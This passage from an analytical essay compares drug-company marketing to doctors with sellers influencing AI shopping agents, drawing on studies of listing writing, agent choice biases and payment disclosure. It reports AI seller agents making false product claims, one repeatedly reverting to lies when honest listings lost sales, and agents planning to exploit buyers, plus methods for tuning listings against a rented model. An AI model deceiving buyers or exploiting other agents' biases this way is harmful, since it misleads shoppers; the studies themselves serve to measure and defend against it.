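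If visits work mainly by informing doctors, they should have the most effect on those who are new to the drug or underrate it, and repeated visits should have less and less effect. Companies should also prefer to visit doctors they haven't visited before.

Marquardt and Ryan tested this on eight heavily promoted new drugs, mostly for lung disease and diabetes, using Medicare prescriptions and records of meals bought by drug companies. Because companies choose which doctors to visit, the researchers needed an instrument, something that affects prescribing only by changing the chance of a visit. They used the distance from a doctor's practice to the nearest academic hospital with strict rules on contact with drug companies. Doctors farther away get more visits, perhaps because representatives don't bother travelling to an area where the main hospital turns them away. *No Free Lunch?* relies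 on similar rules, and the same doubt about habits spreading from strict hospitals applies here.

The results for doctors with no record of prescribing the drug are consistent with learning. For most of the drugs, a visit made these doctors 13 to 36 percentage points more likely to prescribe it at all. But doctors who had prescribed the drug before didn't respond as the learning model predicts. For all eight drugs, those who had prescribed it more in the previous year responded more to a visit, as did those who already prescribed it more often than their patients' characteristics would suggest.

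The companies behaved as if they knew this. They preferred to visit doctors with more experience of the drug. For most of the drugs, they were over 50 percentage points more likely to visit a doctor they had visited the year before than a similar doctor they hadn't. The effect of visits on whether doctors prescribed a drug at all didn't fade in later years either.

One reason for caution is that past prescriptions are a rough measure of what a doctor knows about a drug, because they also reflect how much the doctor likes it. Another is that the benchmark for normal prescribing comes from doctors at strict academic hospitals, who may be slow to adopt good new drugs. *No Free Lunch?* also found the opposite targeting for heart drugs, where companies favoured doctors who would otherwise have prescribed less than average. In the journal version, Marquardt and Ryan report limited support for learning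 as the dominant mechanism but don't rule it out completely. I think doctors can learn from a visit that a drug exists, and that later visits mostly strengthen a preference they already have.

An AI agent that remembers nothing about a product between tasks is more like a doctor who has never prescribed the drug. It has the most to learn from the seller, so an inaccurate account from the seller can do the most harm.

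### A market where AI models write the listings

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had some AI models write product listings and others choose from them. The products were data tools, programs that fetch facts from a website for a fee. These suit the experiment because researchers can find out what each tool does by running it.

The researchers took ten popular tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from a public store. For Amazon, they picked 30 products and 12 facts about each, such as price or best-seller rank, making 360 questions. Before the market opened, they ran every Amazon tool on every product and recorded which questions it could answer. The best tool answered 92% and the next best 83%. Four answered none, although all ten were presented as Amazon data tools. A buyer choosing at random would succeed 28% of the time, compared with 98% for one that always chose a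 suitable tool.

Each tool had its own seller agent. In every round, the agent saw the vendor's original description, a real sample of the tool's output, all the competing listings, and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. The researchers told the agent that its objective was to be selected more often and that it could keep its description or rewrite it in up to 300 characters, but they didn't mention honesty or exaggeration.

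The buyers were two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They received one question at a time and saw only the ten descriptions, listed under code names in random order. A market ran for 20 rounds, and all ten sellers used the same model.

Tang and colleagues measured false claims in two ways:

- an *unsupported claim* is a fact that the listing offers but that was missing from the sample output the seller saw
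- an *overclaimed field* is a fact that the listing offers but that the tool returns for fewer than half of the products.

Suppose a listing says that a tool returns a product's price, rating and best-seller rank. The sample output shows a price and a rating, but in the full test the tool returns a rating for only 10 of the 30 products and never returns a rank. The rank is then both unsupported and overclaimed, while the rating is only overclaimed, because the sample gave the seller reason to believe the tool would return it. The "unsupported" measure is meant to capture dishonesty, and the "overclaimed" measure is meant to capture inaccuracy. The "unsupported" measure is imperfect because a single sample can lack something that the tool usually returns.

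Sellers running on each of the five models added claims to the vendors' original descriptions, and some of these were wrong. The researchers call this growth in claims toolflation. By the final round on Amazon, listings by Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 4.7 unsupported claims, and those by the other four models averaged at most 0.8. The vendors' original descriptions had averaged about 0.5.

| Who wrote the Amazon listings | Success, Claude Code buying | Success, Codex buying | Choices going to the best tool |
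|---|---|---|---|
| The vendors (first round) | 87–88% | 89% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 83% | 49% |
| Grok 4.6 | 94% | 89% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90% | 87% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31% | 29% | 11% |

With four of the models, buyers mostly did as well as before or better, because the new listings showed which facts each tool returned, which made it easier to match a tool to a question. This resembles the argument for sales visits, that a seller who wants to be chosen may still provide useful information. The best tool often lost business to other tools, but those tools could also answer the question.

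The Gemini sellers copied the most popular listings until the descriptions were nearly the same. In one round, six listings opened with the same sentence as the product-data tool's listing, which their sellers had copied. With little left to tell the tools apart, buyers on the two platforms chose the first one listed 61–79% of the time. This position bias amounted to choosing at random, because the researchers shuffled the list for every question. On Instagram, success fell from 77% to 40%, compared with the 35% expected from random choice.

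One of the Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details that couldn't answer any of the questions. Its Gemini seller at first described it more or less accurately, and no buyer chose it. From the fourth round the seller presented it as a source of product data, and buyers chose it up to 53 times a round. The seller twice returned to an accurate description, and both times buyers stopped choosing the tool until the seller resumed its false claims. When the other four models were sellers to the same buyer, they all ended up describing the database as a source of seller contacts, and got no business for it.

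Adding one sentence to the sellers' instructions largely solved the problem. When Tang and colleagues told Gemini 3.8 Flash to describe only what the tool returns, buyers succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 41% over the same rounds without the sentence. When they instead told it that its revenue depended entirely on being selected, buyers' success fell to 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed under either instruction. So the Gemini model could write accurate listings, but in a real market the vendor writes the seller's instructions and may prefer to leave out the one asking for accuracy.

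Ziegler and colleagues also compared representatives' claims with material the seller had available. The representatives contradicted it in about 13% of their statements about their own drugs, while about half of the facts in the Gemini listings were missing from the sample. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap like that is plausible because a representative has to face the same doctor again, while the Gemini sellers faced no penalty. Buyers in the experiment had no reviews and no memory of earlier failures, so a real marketplace should do better than the worst of these results.

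### Second-hand goods and bad ratings

In Wang, Shi and colleagues' *BazaarBench* (2026), 100 agents trade second-hand goods with one another and leave ratings. Their standard instructions are to list only what they own and to describe its condition truthfully. Even so, in 15.4% of the deals the tested sellers made, the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had said.

Very little of this involved false descriptions. Across the five tested models, 58 items were sold after the seller had promised them to more than one buyer, and two after the seller had overstated their condition. When Wang and colleagues added instructions to exploit other traders, the 15.4% figure rose to 33.4%. GPT-5.4 reached 55.5%, while GPT-5.5 rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%. As in *Toolflation*, a listing's honesty depended heavily on which model wrote it.

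*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ratings keep sellers honest when buyers learn a product's quality only after paying. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an older model. A seller earned $4 on a good product sold honestly, $1 on a poor one sold honestly and $6 on a poor one sold as good, which cost the buyer $4. When only ratings restrained sellers, an average of 46 out of 357 sales per run (13%) were deceptive. In interviews before they acted, every seller planned to exploit the end of the market, when a bad rating would no longer matter, though the researchers' questions may have suggested the idea.

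Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with an $8 deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if the claim was false. If p is the chance of a successful challenge, lying about a poor product earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from selling it honestly once p is above 25%. Deceptive sales fell to 14 out of 462, or 3%, and honest trade grew enough that buyers and sellers both gained. The deposits worked less well when the researchers told sellers that they were in a price war. The researchers ran each condition only five times and chose payoffs that made lying profitable, so the direction of these results matters more than their size. The deposit works only if the buyer can prove after the sale that the claim was false.

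### What an agent can check for itself

A busy doctor can't reread a drug's trials between patients. An AI agent can read dozens of pages in the time a shopper takes to read one, so the seller's information advantage should be smaller when accurate information about the product is available and the agent looks for it.

The clearest case is a product the agent can try. Tang and colleagues ran 600 tests to find out what their 20 tools could do, for a total of $8.94, about 1.5 cents each. A buyer could have ignored the descriptions and tried all ten Amazon tools on one product for about 15 cents, but the rules allowed it to choose only one. An operator could also pay for such tests once and share the results with every copy of its agent. Tang and colleagues suggest that the marketplace itself show, beside each description, what the tool has actually returned.

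An agent can't try a suitcase. It can compare the listed dimensions with the airline's limit, probably more reliably than a hurried shopper, but the dimensions come from the seller. If ten shops copied them from the manufacturer's product feed, the agent learns no more about the suitcase's size from ten pages than from one. Reading widely helps only if some of the writers measured or used the suitcase themselves.

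*BazaarBench* unintentionally shows what happens when an inspection can't detect a seller's false claims. Buyers could inspect an item before confirming a purchase in person, but the simulator returned the quality value stored with the listing. When instructed to exploit others, the tested sellers completed 370 deals in which the item was unavailable or its condition overstated. The buyer had inspected first in 356 of them, and the other 14 were shipments, which buyers couldn't inspect before confirming. Wang and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if inspection had revealed the problem and the buyer had refused. The instructions to exploit others had raised the sellers' average weekly earnings from $20 to $33, but with this correction earnings rose only from $17.65 to $18.18, so a reliable inspection would have removed nearly all of the reward for cheating.

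Economists call a product an *experience good* if the buyer learns its quality by using it, and a *credence good* if the buyer may never learn its quality. A suitcase's wheels are an experience good. Many preventive drugs are credence goods, because a patient who has no heart attack can't know whether the drug prevented one. To judge the wheels, an agent can use reviews and return rates from earlier buyers, if they are genuine and the model isn't new. For a credence good, even a large number of honest reviews may reveal little about quality. Only a controlled trial can establish it, and the seller often pays for that trial.

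Agents also don't always use all the information they can access. In Dylan Liu's booking benchmark, the deciding feature often appeared only on a details page that the agent had to open, and in *Magentic Marketplace*, agents usually accepted the first offer they received. Checking uses the operator's time and computing power, while the user bears most of the loss from a bad purchase.

Omissions are harder to catch than false claims, because the agent has to think of the missing fact. In economic theory, if sellers can prove their claims, those with good products will do so, and buyers can assume the worst about the rest. An agent could therefore treat a suitcase with no listed weight as heavy. Doctors could do the same with a representative who says nothing about side effects, though the doctors in Mintzes's study mostly seem not to have done so. Software can follow such a rule every time,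 if someone has worked out which facts a good listing should include. The rule will sometimes be unfair to a small seller who forgot to fill in a field.

Avorn's study of doctors suggests a further problem that checking the listing wouldn't fix. Some of the text a language model learns from was written by companies to promote their products, and the model may not be able to tell what it learned from that text. A model trained on years of advertising for a suitcase brand might treat the claims in a new listing as confirmed because they match what it learned from the advertising. None of these experiments tests for this, but Avorn's method would work. Researchers would choose products for which the advertising and the independent tests disagree, and see which of the two the model repeats.

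## How sellers learn what moves a particular chooser

A seller who knows the audience can decide which facts to stress and which to leave out. Drug companies have long bought data on individual doctors to learn this. A seller studying an AI agent may not need to buy any data, because it can often rent the same model and test it.

### What a drug company knows about a doctor

When an American pharmacy fills a prescription, its records show who wrote it, and most pharmacies sell those records to data firms. Adriane Fugh-Berman, a doctor who studies drug marketing, and Shahram Ahari, who used to sell drugs for Eli Lilly, describe this trade in *Following the Script* (2007). The largest data firm, IMS Health, obtained records of about 70% of the prescriptions filled in community pharmacies. The records leave out patients' names and may identify doctors only by a number. To match numbers to names,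 the firms license a database from the American Medical Association, which earned more than $44 million from its database products in 2005.

Drug companies use the data to rank doctors from one to ten by how much they prescribe, and give the best presents to the tens. They also look for "hidden gems", doctors who prescribe little but would prescribe more after the right approach. They visit specialists too, even though specialists write relatively few prescriptions, because family doctors renew those prescriptions for years.

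The representative then fits the approach to the doctor's temperament. With friendly doctors, Ahari relied on friendship and hardly mentioned his drugs over dinner. He took journal articles to sceptical doctors, asked them to explain the findings to him, and then asked them to try the drug in situations where their explanation seemed to support it. Other doctors agreed with everything to end the visit quickly. Ahari treated their agreement as a promise and checked the prescription data to see who had kept it.

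With that last step, a representative can learn which tactics work on which doctor. Sismondo's *Draining and Constraining Agency* describes a man who covered just over a dozen specialists for one expensive drug. Whenever a doctor's prescriptions fell below the level he wanted, he offered the doctor an unrestricted research grant of $10,000 or $20,000, and more prescriptions followed.

Much of this comes from former insiders, who may exaggerate, and Ahari was a paid expert witness for New Hampshire when it defended its ban on selling the data. But the accounts agree across companies and countries. In *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?*, Kathleen Slattery-Moschkau, another former American representative, describes bought prescribing records and "personality profiles". According to *Qualitative insights into promotion of pharmaceutical products in Bangladesh*, representatives there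 learn to collect details of doctors' families and hobbies, and one multinational sorts doctors into types such as "directing" and "thinking". Some representatives in *Characterizing the interaction between physicians, pharmacists and pharmaceutical representatives* also say that friendly pharmacists tell them which doctors have switched to a competitor.

None of these accounts measures how much profiling adds to sales. The best indirect evidence is the finding in *No Free Lunch?* that companies direct their payments to the doctors who respond most, which would be hard to do without data on individual doctors.

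### Vermont's attempt to stop it

In 2007 Vermont passed a law against this use of prescription records. Without the doctor's consent, pharmacies and insurers could not sell records that identified the doctor or allow anyone to use them for marketing, and drug companies could not use them for marketing either. Researchers, insurers and the police could still use the records. Three data firms and an association of drug manufacturers sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011).

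The justices struck down the law, six to three, for violating free speech. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, objected that it burdened one kind of speech, marketing, and one kind of speaker, drug companies, while the state remained free to use the same records to promote cheaper generics. Vermont therefore had to show that the law directly served a substantial interest and was designed to fit it. Privacy didn't justify the law, because almost anyone except a marketer could still see the records. Nor did lower costs and better health, because Vermont pursued them by making truthful speech less persuasive. Kennedy called doctors a "sophisticated and experienced" audience and pointed out that they can refuse to meet representatives.

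The ruling left some room for other laws. Vermont had not argued that the sales pitches were false or misleading, and Kennedy wrote that the state might have had a stronger case if it had kept the records confidential except in narrow circumstances. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented. He considered the law an ordinary regulation of commerce that only deprived companies of data that could help them write better sales messages.

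Kennedy's two points about doctors fit AI agents poorly. An agent may be sophisticated about arithmetic and still pay much more for a product because of a flattering sentence in its listing, as the headphone experiment showed. It also can't do its job without reading listings. But a court could answer that the shopper also has an interest in hearing truthful claims, so a US law against tailoring listings to AI agents might meet the same objection.

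Such a law would also be hard to apply in practice. Vermont could regulate pharmacies because the data passed through them, but a seller can test its listings on a rented model without using anyone else's records.

### Testing the listing on the buyer

Many developers sell access to their models through a programming interface. If a shopping agent runs on such a model, a suitcase maker can test its listing on the same model. It can copy competitors' listings from a shop's results page, write twenty versions of its own title, ask the model to choose a suitcase a few hundred times per version, and publish the title that gets its suitcase chosen most often. The test could take an afternoon, and shoppers never see the rejected titles. A drug company has to test its pitches on doctors, who remember them, and it spends about $150,000 a year on each primary care representative, by Fugh-Berman and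 Ahari's figures.

The seller's test won't match the real purchase exactly, because it lacks the operator's standing instructions and whatever the agent remembers about its user. So the method works only if the model's preferences are strong enough to hold despite those differences.

Amine Allouah and colleagues measured such preferences in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, using a mock shop called ACES. Each page shows eight products taken from Amazon, in two rows of four. The agent sees a screenshot and a request to pick something good for a typical person. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. On every page they shuffled the positions, randomly changed the prices, ratings and review counts, and gave randomly chosen listings a "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or low-stock tag. Because the tags were assigned at random, better products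 were no more likely to carry one, so any difference in how often agents chose tagged and untagged products reflects the tag itself.

They then fitted a standard choice model, in which each product has an appeal:

appeal = position + tags + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + product's own appeal

P(agent picks product j) = e^(appeal of j) ÷ (sum of e^(appeal) over all eight products)

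The fitting finds the coefficients that best explain the observed choices. A tag with coefficient β multiplies a product's odds of being picked by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, "Overall Pick" has a coefficient of 1.06, so it multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A product that the agent picks 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The tag raises them to about 0.32, a probability of 24.3%.

| A product chosen 10% of the time, after adding | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
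|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 0.1 stars in the rating | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

In the experiment, the researchers assigned the "Overall Pick" label at random, so it gave no information about the product. In a real shop it might reflect good sales or few returns, so an agent that trusts it isn't necessarily making a mistake. But the shop decides which products get the label, so a seller can't add it by rewriting a listing.

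The shop also controls position. If all eight products were identical, an agent with no preference would choose each of them 12.5% of the time. The published coefficients imply these shares instead:

| Model | Top row, 1st | Top row, 2nd | Top row, 3rd | Top row, 4th | Whole bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 26% |
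| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 41% |

All three models favour the top row, but the best position for one model is mediocre for another. With all three, a product gains more from moving up from the bottom row than it loses from a "Sponsored" tag, so a seller can benefit from paying for placement. Position effects remained when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a ranked text list. Telling the agents to ignore position did not significantly change the effect for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only partly reduced it for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

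### What one rewrite gained

Allouah and colleagues also tried the suitcase maker's method. In each category, they let an agent shop 200 times and recorded each product's share of sales. They then picked a random product from those that had sold at least once. They gave GPT-4.1, acting for that product's seller, the page, the product's features and all the sales figures, and asked it to improve the title without inventing features. The agent then shopped another 200 times, with the products in the same shuffled positions.

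On average, the rewrite raised the product's share by 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of the combinations of model and category. The significant gains ranged from 9 to nearly 24 points.

A rewrite with no statistically significant effect may still have helped. If a product starts with a 20% share, the margin of error on the difference between two independent batches of 200 is about 8 points, so a real gain of 4 points would usually go undetected. Reusing the same positions should reduce that margin somewhat. A seller can also run more trials, write more versions and discard the ones that fail, so its best rewrite should beat the average single attempt.

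A desk pad from a brand called Aothia had one of the largest gains. Its old title began "Aothia Leather Desk Pad Protector" and only later mentioned that the pad was non-slip and waterproof. The new one began "Aothia Large PU Leather Desk Pad, Non-Slip Waterproof". Almost every fact in the new title was already in the old one, yet Aothia's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, about 5 with Claude Sonnet 4, and only 2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is hard to see why a clearer title would help one model's customers ten times as much as another's, though some of the gain could be fair reward for clarity.

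### Many copies, one set of preferences

Copies of a single AI model tend to make the same mistakes, and forecasting offers a measure of how closely those mistakes coincide. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model, across four model families. With that correlation, ten copies are worth about as much as 1.4 independent forecasters:

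10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone, which was right 70.2% of the time. If shopping is similar, asking the same agent ten times would help little more than asking once.

Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised it in 2021, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would, because the decision-makers all make the same mistakes.

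Switching to another company's model may help less than one would hope. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of that agreement could come from hard questions that almost any forecaster would get wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much "excess" agreement a researcher finds depends on what the researcher assumes independent models would look like and on which models and questions the researcher includes.

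In shopping tasks, position preferences and the effect of the Aothia title differed from model to model. Ratings had a more consistent effect. Cherep and colleagues found that a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 points in 14 of 17 models, though they note that customer ratings often match objective tests of quality poorly. A clever title may therefore work on one model, but a seller who wants to influence nearly all of them would do better to raise its product's rating, whether honestly or dishonestly.

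### Exploitation without an agreement

Sellers control the listing, while the platform controls its position and badges. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, argues that both can learn to exploit the same weakness in an agent without communicating or even understanding it. The platform notices that some rankings earn more money, the sellers notice that some descriptions win more sales, and the combination hurts shoppers. Competition law mostly targets agreements between rivals, so it could fail to cover this.

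The argument rests on a simulation with one platform, six sellers and an agent whose choices come from a formula instead of a real model. The agent scores each product by its quality and price, then adds bonuses for a high position, a badge and a manipulative description. Over 20,000 rounds, the platform and the sellers try different actions and repeat the profitable ones. Consumer surplus is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

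| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change from fair market |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fair market) | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When only the sellers learn, shoppers gain, because the platform still ranks by quality and the better sellers have more money to spend on polishing their descriptions. The two separate effects add up to a loss of 17.4%, so Affonso attributes the other 19.7 points to the interaction between platform and sellers. With an agent that considers only quality and price, the interaction almost disappears. Affonso also fixed the platform's ranking rule in advance and let only the sellers learn. As long as quality counted for at least a third of the ranking, their tactics did shoppers no harm on average. When the ranking depended entirely on payment, shoppers lost 69%.

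These percentages depend heavily on how Affonso built the agent. In the agent's formula, the best product scores only about 0.05 higher than the worst on quality and price together, while being listed first adds 1.30, so quality and price barely affect the choice. In ACES, by contrast, an extra quarter of a star in a product's rating was enough to cancel Claude Sonnet 4's preference for the top row. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the interaction shrank but was still 10.6 points.

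The platform-only result is also hard to interpret because the sellers bid nothing in those runs. The simulated platform earns money only from bids, so it had no income to learn from. This weakens the estimate of the interaction, but not the comparison between the fair market and the one where everybody learns.

The general argument is still plausible, and it implies that the platform's ranking is the best place to intervene. But "collusion" may be too strong a word, since real platforms sell placement openly.

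### How long a seller's knowledge lasts

A model's choices can change overnight, much faster than a doctor's habits. While Allouah and colleagues were writing, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview slightly favoured the bottom row, and the release clearly favoured the top. The most popular office lamp and toilet paper also changed, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, though the products were the same. A seller that had tuned its listing to the preview would have had to tune it again for the release.

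Repeating the tests after a model update costs little, though. A large brand, or an agency working for hundreds of sellers, could do it the same day, while a small shop might not know that there had been an update. Updates may therefore protect shoppers less than they hurt small sellers. What sellers learn can also stay accurate for a while between updates. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change between early August and late September 2025.

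Because models differ, sellers gain less from tailoring their marketing to any one of them, but only if shoppers use many different agents. If most shoppers use the same two or three, a seller can test its marketing on all of them.

The strongest defence is an operator's ability to correct a weakness in every copy of an agent at once. But the operator has to find the weakness first, and the obvious fix may fail, as telling agents to ignore position did. The researchers had more success telling the agents to put price first, which cut the advantage of "Overall Pick" almost to zero, although some position preference remained. Shoppers who care mostly about price can give that instruction themselves.

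Sellers also gain less when their rivals use the same tactic. Only one seller in ACES rewrote its product title, and its new customers came from the other seven. If all eight had rewritten theirs, much of the advantage could have canceled out. Buecheler and colleagues describe earlier research in which specially crafted web pages led live AI search assistants to promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended all the products less often.

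### Whether real sellers do this

That earlier research shows the method can work on systems in public use, but researchers wrote the pages, and the seller in ACES was simulated. Nobody appears to have documented a real seller that tuned its listings on a model and then won more purchases from agents.

Some sellers have probably tried this already. Writing pages for AI systems is known as generative engine optimisation, and a fifth of the consumer-products executives in EY's survey believed that their company could already influence what AI recommends. This shows interest and confidence, but not that the methods work. A company selling such services may show that AI recommended a client's products more often after a rewrite, but the Gemini update changed some products' shares by 25 points without any rewrite. A convincing test would compare the rewritten listings with similar ones that the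 company left unchanged over the same weeks.

Outsiders could look for evidence of tuning without any seller's cooperation. If sellers are tuning listings to particular models, product titles should change in bursts soon after a major model update, and the new titles should do better on the updated model than on its rivals.

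## Disclosure: what it did for doctors and what it can do for AI agents

Outsiders would have less to investigate if sellers and operators had to disclose the payments between them. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) points out that virtually every policy against conflicts of interest includes disclosure, and some require nothing else. Disclosure is easy to agree on because it lets the payments continue.

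Whether disclosure helps depends on who uses the information. A patient who learns that a drug company pays the doctor could discount the doctor's advice or see someone else. A doctor who learns that a company funded a trial could read the trial more sceptically. Researchers and enforcers could use payment records to measure what payments do and catch illegal ones. Disclosure may also work before anyone reads it, if people turn down payments they wouldn't want on record.

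### What American companies have to report

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals. The law now also covers nurse practitioners, physician assistants and a few similar professions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, publishes the reports in an online database, Open Payments. CMS stresses in *Open Payments Program Year 2025* (2026) that the programme doesn't prohibit any payment and that a record doesn't imply anything improper.

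Each record lists the recipient, the payment and any drug or device connected with it. In 2026, companies must report any payment worth at least $13.82, according to CMS's *Data Collection*. They must also report smaller payments if a recipient's total for the year exceeds $138.13.

For 2025, 1,833 companies reported 17.07 million records worth $14.67 billion, according to CMS's *Data Overview*. Research accounted for $9.50 billion of that, and doctors' ownership stakes in the companies for $1.25 billion. The other $3.92 billion was "general payments", such as meals, travel and speaking fees, up about 18% from the $3.33 billion CMS had reported for 2024. More than a decade of public disclosure hasn't stopped the payments, though nobody knows how large they would be without it.

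The records also appear slowly. Companies submit a year's data the following February and March, recipients have until mid-May to review it, and CMS publishes it by the end of June. A patient whose doctor had lunch with a sales representative in January 2025 might not have found out until June 2026.

### Patients rarely look

Few patients use the database. For *Effect of the public disclosure of industry payments information on patients*, Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues surveyed 2,180 American adults in September 2014, as the first records came out, and again two years later. By then, 13% knew the information was public, and 3% knew whether their own doctor had taken payments. An earlier study they cite found that 1.5% of people had used the database, although about 65% of patients see a doctor who has recently received a payment.

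Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont already had their own disclosure laws, so Kanter and colleagues used residents of those states as a comparison group. Relative to that group, awareness that the data were public rose by 9.6 percentage points in the rest of the country. Most of that difference came from a fall in awareness in the three states. Elsewhere, awareness rose by only about three points, and people's knowledge of whether their own doctor had received payments didn't rise.

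*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) tested whether patients act on payment information when it is sent to them. The study covered 1,903 patients at a large American hospital whose doctors had each earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Some patients, chosen at random, received the information in their appointment reminder. They knew more about their doctor's finances than the other patients did, but they were no more likely to miss or cancel the appointment, and they trusted the doctor about as much. A patient may have good reasons to keep an appointment with a specialist who also consults for a drug company. But if most patients respond like this, telling them about payments won't put much pressure on doctors to refuse them.

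National disclosure may have reduced trust in doctors indiscriminately. In *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019), people's trust in their own doctor fell by 0.56 points on a scale from 5 to 25, relative to people in states that already had disclosure. Trust fell whether or not people knew that their doctor had taken payments, so doctors who had taken none probably lost some trust too. The comparison group had only 144 people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

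### Doctors may change before anyone looks

Massachusetts introduced its disclosure law in 2009, and researchers have used neighbouring states to estimate what it did to prescribing. The method, known as difference-in-differences, is:

effect = (change in Massachusetts) − (change in the comparison states)

Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, applied it to doctors on either side of the state border, using a large insurer's claims from 2006 to 2011. They found that prescriptions fell by 46–54% for branded statins, 50–56% for branded antidepressants and 31–32% for branded antipsychotics, according to INFORMS's *Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing* (2020). Prescriptions for generic drugs in the same classes also fell, by 25–33%. Guo and colleagues suggest that doctors started to monitor themselves and diagnosed less freely.

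That could explain some of the fall in generics, but their makers don't usually pay doctors, so a drop of a quarter or more is surprising. Something else probably changed as well, such as which patients the insurer covered.

Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, studied the same law using retail prescriptions for 262 drugs by 5,730 doctors in five states. Brand-name prescribing fell too, but only by about 4%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*. This smaller estimate is easier to believe, since one more payment to a doctor raises prescribing of the drug by a similar amount. The Massachusetts law also limited some gifts and meals, so disclosure may not have caused even the full 4% drop.

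Chao and Larkin found that prescribing began to fall before the state had published any data, so patients' reactions to the data can't have caused the early decline. They suggest that some doctors wanted to avoid looking biased. Prescribing didn't change significantly among doctors who still accepted many meals after the law. Disclosure seems to have mainly influenced doctors who were uneasy about the payments.

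This may explain why the national database had so little effect on payments when it went online. In *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021) tracked $100 million in payments from 16 diabetes brands to 50,000 doctors and found no significant change on average. Companies and doctors had known about the law since data collection began, so doctors who cared about their reputation could have stopped accepting payments before the database went online.

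Payments may even have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily. Manchanda told Medical Xpress (2019) that companies seemed to move money towards their more loyal doctors. Open Payments, a database meant to protect patients, also lets each company see which doctors its competitors pay and how much, which can help it decide which doctors to target.

*Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* found that surgeons received more payments, mostly food and drink, after the national law, but the median payment was smaller. Cheap meals are also associated with more prescribing, so a switch from larger payments to lunches may not help patients much.

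### When advisers admit a conflict

Laboratory experiments suggest that disclosure can make advice worse. In the best-known one, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), some students guessed the value of coins in jars. They saw each jar from a distance for about ten seconds. Other students, acting as advisers, examined it closely and suggested a value. Guessers and some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while other advisers earned more when it was too high.

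Cain's dissertation reports the average advice for six jars, which were worth $18.16 on average:

| Adviser earns more if the guess is | Guesser knows this | Average advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | $16.48 |
| Too high | No | $20.16 |
| Too high | Yes | $24.16 |

Disclosing the conflict led advisers to exaggerate by another $4. Guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it, so they earned less than guessers who weren't told about the conflict, and their advisers earned more.

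The exaggeration has two likely causes. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. In a follow-up study, participants judged biased advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict of interest.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure people to follow the advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice with different prizes, and some advisers gained only if the person chose the worse die. When these advisers recommended the worse die, 52% of people took it if the conflict was hidden and 81% if the adviser disclosed it. After the disclosure, people trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable rejecting it, because refusing would now suggest that the adviser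 was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when they learned of the conflict from someone else or chose in private.

### Advisers who can refuse the money

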